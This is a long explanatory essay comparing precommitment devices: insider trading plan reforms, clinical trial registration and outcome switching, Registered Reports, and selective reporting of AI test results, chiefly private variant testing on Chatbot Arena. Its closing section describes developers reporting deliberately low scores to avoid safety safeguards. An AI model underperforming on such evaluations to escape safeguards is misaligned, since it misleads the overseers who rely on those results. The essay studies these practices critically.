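In *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the accounting and finance professors Ye, Zeng and Zhang studied whole companies that stopped using plans. They reason that if these companies had stopped only because of the extra paperwork and delay, their insiders' plan sales should not have predicted price falls. The sales did predict them, so the companies that stopped appear to have been mostly those whose insiders had exploited the old rule. More companies began using plans after the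 reform, and the professors found no sign of opportunism among them. This is fairly good evidence against the Bar Association's prediction, at least for companies as a whole.

### A study that found no fall in executives' returns

Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten reach a less favourable conclusion in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*. In the 158,000 sales they studied, the reform ended the suspicious types of trade, but executives' abnormal returns did not decline.

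They suggest two plausible explanations. Many companies may have policed their executives before the reform, so the new rule affected few people who would otherwise have cheated. Executives may also have moved their opportunistic trades to the edge of what the rule allows. An executive who learns that a big customer will leave in five months can adopt a plan today, wait 91 days and still sell in time. She would have to sign a false certificate, but the dates would not look suspicious.

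One would expect the cluster of sales 90 to 120 days after adoption if executives were doing this, but also if honest executives wanted their money as soon as the law permits. Measuring returns after these sales separately would help distinguish the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues do not do so.

The two studies use different data. Divakaruni and colleagues linked every sale in their sample to an adoption date, while Kim and colleagues had the date for about 54,000 of their 90,000 plan sales and identified the rest as plan sales from a checkbox or footnote. Kim and colleagues' main result also depends on a short comparison period. When they extend that period, the result moves closer to that of Divakaruni and colleagues.

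Both studies indicate that a fixed waiting period stops executives from trading soon after they adopt a plan. The evidence that executives now profit less from what they know is weaker. Kim and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that plan sales became less well timed than in 2021 and 2022, but they can't show that the waiting period caused most of the change. Divakaruni and colleagues show that ending a suspicious type of trade need not reduce executives' overall gains, but they do not establish which of their explanations is right.

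### The role of company compliance programmes

Executives must also follow their employer's own trading rules, which are often stricter than the law. In *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) argue that changes in these rules could explain part of what Kim and colleagues found. In one survey, more than 90% of public companies had an insider-trading policy. Many companies ban trading for part of each quarter, and many require their lawyers to approve any plan before an executive adopts, changes or ends it.

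Companies had several reasons to tighten these policies between 2020 and 2023. In 2021, the SEC sued Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, who had bought shares in a similar company after learning in confidence that Medivation was about to be acquired. The SEC, and later the court that allowed the case to proceed, relied partly on Medivation's own policy, which forbade employees to use confidential information for personal trading. Law firms told clients to review their policies after this case and again when the SEC proposed its amendments. In November 2022, Morrison & Foerster advised companies to adopt cooling-off periods before the rule required them.

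The share of quick sales stayed at around 30% until the amendments took effect and then fell almost to zero. This timing suggests that the law caused the drop. If companies had gradually introduced their own waiting periods, the share would have declined gradually from 2021.

The reason returns improved is less clear. Relative to other sales, 30-day returns after plan sales improved by 2.3 points at companies where quick sales had been common and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The new rule affected the first group most, but those companies also had the most room to improve their own controls. The waiting period does not explain the results for individuals very well. Returns after plan sales rose by 1.6 points for insiders who had previously sold quickly and by 2.7 points for those who had not, though the difference could be due to chance. Stricter approval by company lawyers could also explain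 the improvement, since it would affect both kinds of insider.

Honigsberg and Jackson see the two explanations as complementary, since the amendments may have worked partly by prompting companies to improve their controls. If so, the same legal text might achieve less where no lawyers check compliance before each trade.

### Cancelled plans and backdated gifts

The amendments did much less about cancellation. A company must disclose that an executive has ended a plan, but only in its next quarterly or annual report. Kim and colleagues describe this as an apparent compromise between no disclosure and immediate disclosure. Several organisations had told the SEC that immediate disclosure could reveal confidential news. If a chief executive suddenly stops selling shares, for example, investors might guess that her company is about to receive a takeover offer, and sophisticated investors would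 be best placed to profit.

Kim and colleagues found 687 mentions of terminated plans in company reports. They excluded cases in which the executive had left the company, the plan had run its course or a new plan had replaced it. This left 311 terminations between June 2023 and June 2025. On average, the executive ended the plan 213 days after adopting it, with 246 days still to run.

Share prices rose after these terminations. The average abnormal return was 1.5% over 30 days, which could be chance, but it reached 4.5% over 60 days, 6.8% over 90 days and 10.7% over 180 days. Companies disclosed the terminations an average of 82 days after they happened, and announced only two promptly. An investor who waited for the disclosure would therefore usually have missed more than half of the gain.

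One would expect this pattern if some executives cancelled because they knew good news was coming. Before the reform, the law firm Wilson Sonsini told the SEC that some executives cancel sales that are about to take place at very favourable prices because they want to avoid even the appearance of taking advantage. This more innocent explanation could account for why share prices also rose before the terminations, but not why they kept rising for months afterwards.

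Shares also slightly outperformed the benchmark after plan sales that went ahead in this period, so not all of the 10.7% is due to good timing. Terminations were rare, and the disclosure requirement may have discouraged others. Nobody has comprehensive records of terminations before 2023, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether executives now cancel less often.

Gifts of shares provide a contrast. In the US, people who give shares to charity can deduct their value from taxable income, so a higher share price on the date of the gift means a larger deduction. Before the reform, insiders could report a gift as late as 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. An executive who gave shares in May could look back in December, pick the day when the price had peaked and claim to have made the gift then, a practice called backdating.

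After the SEC required insiders to report gifts within two business days, the average reporting delay fell from 55 days to 5. Before the reform, share prices tended to peak around the date of gifts worth more than $1 million, but this pattern disappeared afterwards. Returns in the 180 days after a gift were 6.5 points higher than before the reform for gifts above $1 million, and 15.4 points higher for gifts above $10 million. Returns did not show this increase across gifts of all sizes, perhaps because backdating a small gift saves little tax. The total value of gifts did not fall.

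Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might also deter opportunistic cancellations. The comparison with gifts supports this only partly. Backdating a gift requires the executive to see how the price moves before reporting, so a two-day deadline makes it nearly impossible. Cancelling a sale requires no such delay. Having to announce the cancellation immediately would expose her to suspicion and reduce the information gap between her and other investors, but she could still keep her shares and profit from the good news.

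Disclosure can change behaviour even when it reveals nothing new. Outsiders could already work out when companies granted stock options close to important announcements, because both dates were public. Once companies had to list these grants separately, the share of option grants made close to earnings announcements or company reports fell from 13.1% to 9.3%, apparently because companies wanted to avoid looking suspicious. However, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that such grants had been well timed for their recipients before the reform, so the drop may not have prevented any abuse.

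The rule on gifts may also have led some companies to spend less on research and development. *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026) describes a study by business-school researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Penn State, who found such cuts after the reform at companies whose insiders had often made gifts on days with unusually high share prices. It isn't obvious why a reporting deadline for personal gifts would affect a company's research budget, so other studies would need to confirm the result before it counted for much against the rule.

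### Whether share prices became less accurate

Some economists argue that insider trading helps move share prices closer to what companies are worth. If an executive sells on bad news, the price starts to fall before the announcement. A rule that stops her could therefore make prices less accurate. Other economists argue that outsiders do more research when they don't have to compete with insiders.

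Kim and colleagues tested this with variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over different lengths of time. In an efficient market, price changes should be unpredictable, so the variance of returns over 15 seconds should be three times the variance over 5 seconds. After the reform, the ratios moved further from their expected values at companies where quick sales had been common than at other companies. For the ratio of 15 seconds to 5 seconds, which should equal 1 after scaling, the relative change was 0.010. The ratios for the longest intervals, 15 and 30 minutes, showed no clear change.

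Even if this effect is real, its connection to insider trading is not very clear. An executive's private information usually concerns events weeks or months away, while these ratios measure how prices behave over seconds and minutes.

Ye and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in share prices after the reform. They compared companies whose insiders used plans with companies whose insiders did not, and found no significant change in any of five measures of how much information share prices contain. They also found that people looked up the affected companies' filings in the SEC's online database more often after the reform, even excluding insiders' trade reports. This suggests that outsiders did more research once insiders had less of an advantage. The comparison could still have missed a small loss of accuracy limited to the companies with the most quick sales, because it treats all companies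 that used plans as one group. The evidence that the reform made prices less accurate is weak.

### The Peizer case

The reform also coincided with the prominent prosecution of Terren Peizer, Ontrak's chairman. He adopted two trading plans in 2021 when, according to prosecutors, he had inside information about the loss of a major customer. He began selling within days and avoided losses of about $12.7 million. Under the amended rule, he would have had no defence for sales so soon after adopting the plans.

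The SEC and the Department of Justice announced parallel cases on 1 March 2023, two days after the cooling-off period took effect. The Justice Department's case was the first criminal prosecution for insider trading under a Rule 10b5-1 plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the prosecution may have frightened other executives into behaving better, and that they can't fully separate its effect from the new rule's.

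A jury convicted Peizer in 2024, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2026. A pardon covers only criminal offences, so the SEC could have continued its civil case, but it dismissed that case in August 2026.

A penalty deters people only as much as they expect it to last. In the drug-trial example, a penalty of $30 a share made the right to cancel worthless. But if the executive thinks there is an even chance that somebody will later waive it, its expected cost falls to $15 a share, and the right to cancel is again worth $7.50 a share. Schelling's house buyer had a similar problem, because the third party to his bet could release him from it.

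Peizer's case shows that a penalty can disappear after a conviction, because the president and the regulator can each decide later not to enforce it. A waiting period is less vulnerable to this when a company's lawyers check the dates before any shares are sold. One pardon does not show how often officials waive such penalties, and Peizer still went through a public trial and conviction. There is also no evidence yet on whether other executives became bolder, since the sales that Kim and colleagues studied ended in 2024.

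## Registered trials and preregistered studies: what happened when researchers fixed their plans in advance

In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the register to a 1997 statute, the first law to require researchers to register trials. By 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required trials published in its members' journals to have been registered before the first patient enrolled.

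Medical trials typically compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not. Researchers measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing, a single measure has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, and ten unrelated measures have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of giving at least one.

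A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the data has an option much like the executive's right to cancel a share sale. To remove that option, researchers must name in advance a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, and list the others as secondary outcomes. Psychologists and economists have adopted a broader practice called preregistration, in which they publish a dated record of a study's questions, measures and planned analysis before they know the results.

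| What researchers fix in advance | What this is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The date, before any data exist | Presenting a pattern found in the data as a prediction |
| The primary outcome and when to measure it | Picking whichever measure came out best |
| The sample size, or a rule for stopping | Stopping at a moment when the results look good |
| Who to exclude and how to analyse the data | Trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable |
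| A public entry for every study | Dropping disappointing studies without trace |

Outsiders can check these commitments only if they can find the original plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for plans that were permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify and held by a third party. A document on a researcher's own computer would not qualify, because the researcher could rewrite it and change the date.

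### Registering once the data exist

Some researchers use selective timing, registering a trial only after it is over. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials from leading medical journals. Researchers had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them. They had registered another 48 after completion, and 89 had no registration.

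Ten years later, nearly all trials were registered, but late registration was still common. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found that only four of 559 trials were unregistered, but 92 (16.5%) were registered after completion. The two samples cover different journals, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that many researchers met the requirement to have a registration number without publicly committing to a plan in advance.

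Registering a trial before it ends is a weak safeguard if researchers can already see early data. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 as preregistered because the trials had been registered before their end dates. Only 29 of those had been registered before the trial started.

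Researchers can also fill in parts of a registry entry after its registration date. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that, for 19 of 346 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, researchers supplied the original primary outcome at least 30 days after the registration date.

Late registration may be an oversight, but it can't show that the researchers chose their outcome before seeing the data. Journals could enforce timely registration without judging anyone's motives, because they need only compare dates, as company lawyers do to check a cooling-off period.

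### Stopping early and not publishing

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to stop a trial early. If a drug is clearly saving lives, it is wrong to keep withholding it from the comparison group. A committee therefore looks at the results while the trial is running. But each look is another opportunity for a significant difference to appear by chance. If the committee checks a useless drug five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

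Formal stopping rules deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. But a trial is still most likely to meet the threshold for stopping when its estimate is higher than the truth, and stopping at that point makes the overestimate the final result.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that researchers had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but were not stopped early. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no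 significant benefit.

The exaggeration depended heavily on how many deaths, heart attacks or other relevant events had occurred before the trial stopped. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500 and 0.88 for those with more. About three-quarters of the stopped trials had a formal stopping rule, but the rule made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the number of events. Precommitting to stop only on strong evidence was therefore not enough to prevent exaggeration, and Bassler and colleagues recommend rules that also require a large number of events.

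Critics of this work point to cancer trials in which the results changed little between early stopping and later follow-up. Simulations also show that early stopping exaggerates a treatment's effect only slightly when the true effect is large. Bassler and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance whether the effect is large. Another possible objection is that removing the luckiest trials from a group makes the rest look worse than they should. But only 13% of the comparison trials reported a stopping rule, so most of them probably weren't trials that could have stopped early but didn't.

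Researchers also have professional reasons to stop a trial early when the results look good. The most prestigious general medical journals published 68% of the trials that stopped early, compared with 30% of the others. Under a current reporting guideline, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should state why they stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played.

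Leaving a completed trial unpublished is more like the executive's cancelled share sale. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) followed 544 registered trials and found that 30% had led to no report of any kind. Some may have gone unreported because they failed to recruit patients, rather than because their results were bad. But registration lets outsiders count unreported trials, whereas they usually couldn't count share sales cancelled before 2023.

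### Switching the primary outcome

Researchers can also publish a trial but change its primary outcome. Mathieu and colleagues found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 46 (31%) of the 147 properly registered trials in their sample. They could assess the effect of the change in only 23 of the 46, because a reader often can't find out what the original outcome showed. In 19 of those 23, the change favoured a statistically significant result.

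Other audits found similar rates. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies and found a median of 31%. The 2019 audit found changes in 33% of 389 trials, and *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major ones in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. The most common change in the 2024 audit was to the time of measurement. A drug that relieves pain after four weeks but not after twelve can look effective or useless depending on which result the researchers report.

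These figures don't measure how often researchers acted dishonestly. Eight studies in Jones and colleagues' review checked whether switching favoured significant results, and found that it did in about half of the trials. That proportion is lower than Mathieu and colleagues' 19 out of 23, but the reviewers thought it was an underestimate because so many of the original results were missing.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether journals would correct misreported outcomes. They checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015, comparing each with the plan made before it began. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

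The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58. This rate of 87% is much higher than in other audits because it includes secondary and added outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* together received 31 letters and rejected them all, while *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

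Some journal editors placed the responsibility on others. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison had taken the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with how many unplanned outcomes they printed.

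Goldacre and colleagues found that one trial had three different sets of outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Like an executive with overlapping plans, the researchers could have followed any of the three and pointed to a document that supported them.

### Plans that fit several analyses

A vague plan gives researchers much of the freedom they would have with no plan, without requiring them to break it. In the audits from 2009, 2018 and 2019, about one trial in eight had a registered primary outcome that was missing or too unclear to compare with the published one.

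In economics, researchers can register a trial without attaching a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how. Of the 83 preregistered articles that Brodeur and colleagues studied, only 44 had such a plan. Some registrations listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather than something specific like "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the main estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Estimates matched the registration more often when it was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%), because a vague description fits more outcomes.

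Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results and counted how many fell just above and just below the threshold for significance. A jump in the count just above the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results were significant, or that journals preferred papers with significant results. Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a pre-analysis plan.

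They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one. A value of 1 would mean no preference.

| Trials | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a pre-analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a pre-analysis plan | 1.38 |

This is limited evidence that detail matters more than registration. Trials with a pre-analysis plan had fewer suspicious borderline results than registered trials without one, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write detailed plans, and Brodeur and colleagues note that the benefit might not last if journals required such plans.

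### Whether registration reduced favourable results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before and after 2000. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, only 2 of 25 did. All the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

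The later trials also suggest how so many of the earlier ones might have succeeded. In 12 of the 25, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have reported success in nearly half of the trials.

But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute took a more direct part in running trials. Also, by Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so their researchers could not have used ClinicalTrials.gov before they started. Registering midway could still have constrained what they reported, but that is a weaker commitment than the comparison seems to imply.

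Disappointing results are also common in very large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in the pattern of results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Brodeur and colleagues also cite Oostrom, who found that registration requirements reduced the bias in favour of sponsors' drugs. Registration probably helped in some areas of medicine, but Kaplan and Irvin's figures are too confounded to show how much.

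### Accepting a paper before the results exist

All these commitments leave researchers with an incentive to find positive results, because journals prefer to publish such results. In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that journals judge research by its procedures alone. In 2013, journals including *Cortex* began to offer Registered Reports, a format based on this idea, and by the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review 295 journals offered it.

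Researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they do the study, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. Reviewers then check the finished paper against the plan, but they may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them clearly.

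In the option-value formula, *A* is now what a researcher gains by reporting her planned analysis, and *B* is what she gains by switching to a more flattering one. If the journal will publish the planned analysis whatever the results, *B* is no longer larger than *A*, so the freedom to switch has no value. She might lose the publication by switching, since reviewers compare the paper with the plan.

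Positive findings still bring some reward. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) found that even among Registered Reports, papers with more positive findings attracted more citations.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

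Preregistration without a promise to publish seems to make less difference. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two comparisons in psychology where positive results were less common in preregistered papers than in others. The rates were 64% and 79% in one comparison, and 48% and 66% in the other. Both groups of preregistered papers included some Registered Reports, which would tend to widen the gap. The paper's own comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered found no such difference.

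Scheel and colleagues' result may arise because researchers ask different questions in Registered Reports. Researchers who know that a journal will publish a negative result are freer to test unlikely hypotheses, and the format may attract people who would have reported their results honestly anyway. O'Mahony matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching can't fully rule out such differences, however, because it is hard to measure how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand.

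An older example from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, avoids part of this problem. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published an early form of Registered Report from 1976 to 1992. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) recounts that these papers contained fewer significant results than conventional ones. If psychic abilities do not exist, every hypothesis was false, so riskier hypotheses can't explain the gap, but it could still be that more careful researchers chose the format.

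The objection also can't explain why the rate in ordinary papers is so high. A well-designed study might have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, with studies this good, they would confirm about 90% of them. A rate of 96% therefore implies that researchers or journals are filtering the results. It remains uncertain how much of the gap between ordinary papers and Registered Reports comes from removing that filter, and how much comes from studying different questions.

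### When a change of plan is legitimate

Researchers should sometimes depart from their plan because of what they learn during a study. More people may drop out than expected, the data may not suit the planned statistical test, or the plan may contain a mistake. Editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" in a reply to the COMPare team.

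This is a good argument against banning changes, but the reporting guideline that COMPare applied allows them if researchers declare them and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues counted every declared change as correct reporting, yet researchers declared only 14% of the outcomes they had added. In the malaria audit, four of 466 publications gave specific reasons for discrepancies in the primary outcome, such as delays caused by COVID-19.

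Psychologists also often failed to disclose changes to their plans. Claesen and colleagues looked at papers that the journal *Psychological Science* had given a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 contained at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

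Many such changes may have been harmless, and Claesen and colleagues did not test whether they favoured the researchers' hypotheses. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. But when researchers don't mention a change, the badge encourages readers to assume there wasn't one, and they will.

Disclosure lets readers ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way. The answer is clearly yes if they made the change before anyone had seen the results. For later changes, researchers can report the analysis both ways. The researchers in another study in the sample excluded four people who had clearly ignored the instructions, explained that their plan had not provided for this, and reported that including the four changed none of the results. Goldacre and colleagues likewise disclosed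 that two outcomes they added at the end of the COMPare study were not in the original protocol, and explained why they had added them.

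## Choosing which AI test results to report

An AI developer who dislikes a test result can repeat the test the same afternoon, while a medical researcher would need new patients, money and often years to repeat a trial. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and that researchers have many ways to vary it. The table shows how a developer's choices could raise or lower a result.

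| Choice | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Which version to test | The best of many variants | A version trained to refuse dangerous requests |
| When to test | After more training on similar questions | Before training is complete |
| Prompts and tools | Instructions refined over many trial runs, with web search and code tools | One plain question and no tools |
| Number of attempts | Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds | Counting only the first attempt |
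| What score counts as a pass | A mark just below the model's result | A mark just above it |
| What to publish | Tests on which the model did well | Tests on which it failed |

Most of these choices have no single correct answer. In the British cyberattack exercise, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. A developer could accurately report this as a 20% success rate or as proof that the model can complete the exercise. At a 20% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

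Researchers often settle these questions only after they have seen some results. Vaccaro notes that they commonly refine a prompt in response to the model's answers, then report only the final version. To show how much these choices can matter, she simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The AI models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed the human bias, and leave out the combinations in which it disappeared.

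The definition of success can matter as much as the prompt. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. The model's accuracy was close to 100% at predicting whether a post would be shared at least ten times, because few posts are. The same model and data explained about 35% of the variation in the number of shares.

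### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model 400 points ahead of another should win ten votes for every one it loses. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), investors and technology companies treat the rankings as a credible sign of quality.

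Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model before choosing which to release, and did not have to publish the other variants' scores. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

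A company with 27 private variants is in much the same position as an executive with 27 overlapping trading plans.

Meta's listed model also differed from the one it gave the public. In April 2025, Arena acknowledged that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was an experimental one, customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog. Arena added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

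Private variants also collect questions from Arena's visitors, which developers can use for training. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of contests against a fixed opponent on Arena-style questions, while the version that got 70% of its training examples from Arena won 49.9%. The second version did slightly worse than the first on a general knowledge test. Arena objected that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it didn't measure performance on the live site. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the lack of improvement on the general knowledge test still suggests that a model can learn to please Arena's voters without becoming more capable overall.

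### How much luck adds to the best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 copies of the same model. Each copy's score depends partly on which voters and questions it gets. If this noise follows a bell curve, any one copy has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the model's true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46% (1 − 0.977^27).

The expected score of the best copy is:

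true level + *c* × (standard deviation of the noise)

where *c* depends only on the number of copies.

| Copies tested | Expected advantage of the best one (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first ten or so copies. Singh and colleagues tested the smallest case by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would score about 22 points above the average copy.

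Hays and colleagues report that in 2026 the top model beat the 20th-place model in only 58% of contests. This corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. A gain of 22 points would then be worth about seven places, although the noise estimate comes from a year earlier and a less heavily tested model.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

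Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants whose scores averaged 1,200 and measured how far the best one rose above the average. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. As Arena pointed out, the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By the table above, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Both are well above 11, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

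Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If a company chooses a model based on 3,000 votes and the model then collects another 3,000, about half of the advantage it gained by luck remains. But even 11 points would move a model up three or four places, and many people look at a ranking in the first days after a release.

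Arena also argued that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is right when the variants really differ. In another of the Cohere tests, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, so the company would have had good reason to prefer the first. The ranking is still unfair to a company that submits only one model, because its score does not benefit from selection. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that such selection could let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

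### What Arena changed

Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so nobody can just report the highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed and thought this answer skipped over the paper's point. The rule does little to prevent selection, because the company can see the scores before deciding which model to release.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Equal access would be fairer, but it would make selective reporting more common.

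Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A limit of three would reduce the expected advantage from 2.00 to 0.85 standard deviations, if the company could not keep replacing the variants. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a company had tested to get its best score.

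Arena adopted neither rule in its reply. Instead, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a "preliminary" tag from 18 September 2025. The tag is broader than the original promise because it covers any model that a company tested anonymously and then released. It is also vaguer, because it lasts until there are "enough" new votes.

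A stronger fix would be to discard the votes that the company saw before making its choice, which would completely remove the advantage it gained from luck. This seems practical, since in July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it did not explain why in the changelog.

Hays and colleagues propose another solution, for cases where a company publicly enters several near-copies. Each company ranks its own models. If the votes contradict its ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1,052 and B scores 1,069, both get 1,052. If A scores higher, it keeps its score. Either way, copy A gets the score it would have had alone, apart from small effects of the extra competitor, and copy B adds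 nothing. Any remaining advantage is at most proportional to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of votes for each pair of models. The company has to submit its ranking before it sees the votes, since otherwise it could put the lucky copy first.

Arena itself sometimes changes a measure after seeing results. In September 2026, it redefined its score for how well AI agents respond to correction. The old score gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time, and Arena said this version had missed an advantage of the newest models. The change therefore helped the strongest companies. But Arena announced it, gave a reason that would apply to any model and promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definition, which would let outsiders check who gained.

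### When a low score is convenient

Safety frameworks reverse the incentive by giving developers a reason to report low scores, since a model that scores low avoids extra safeguards or a delayed release. Selective reporting can also bias results in this direction. The worst of 27 equally good runs would score about two standard deviations too low.

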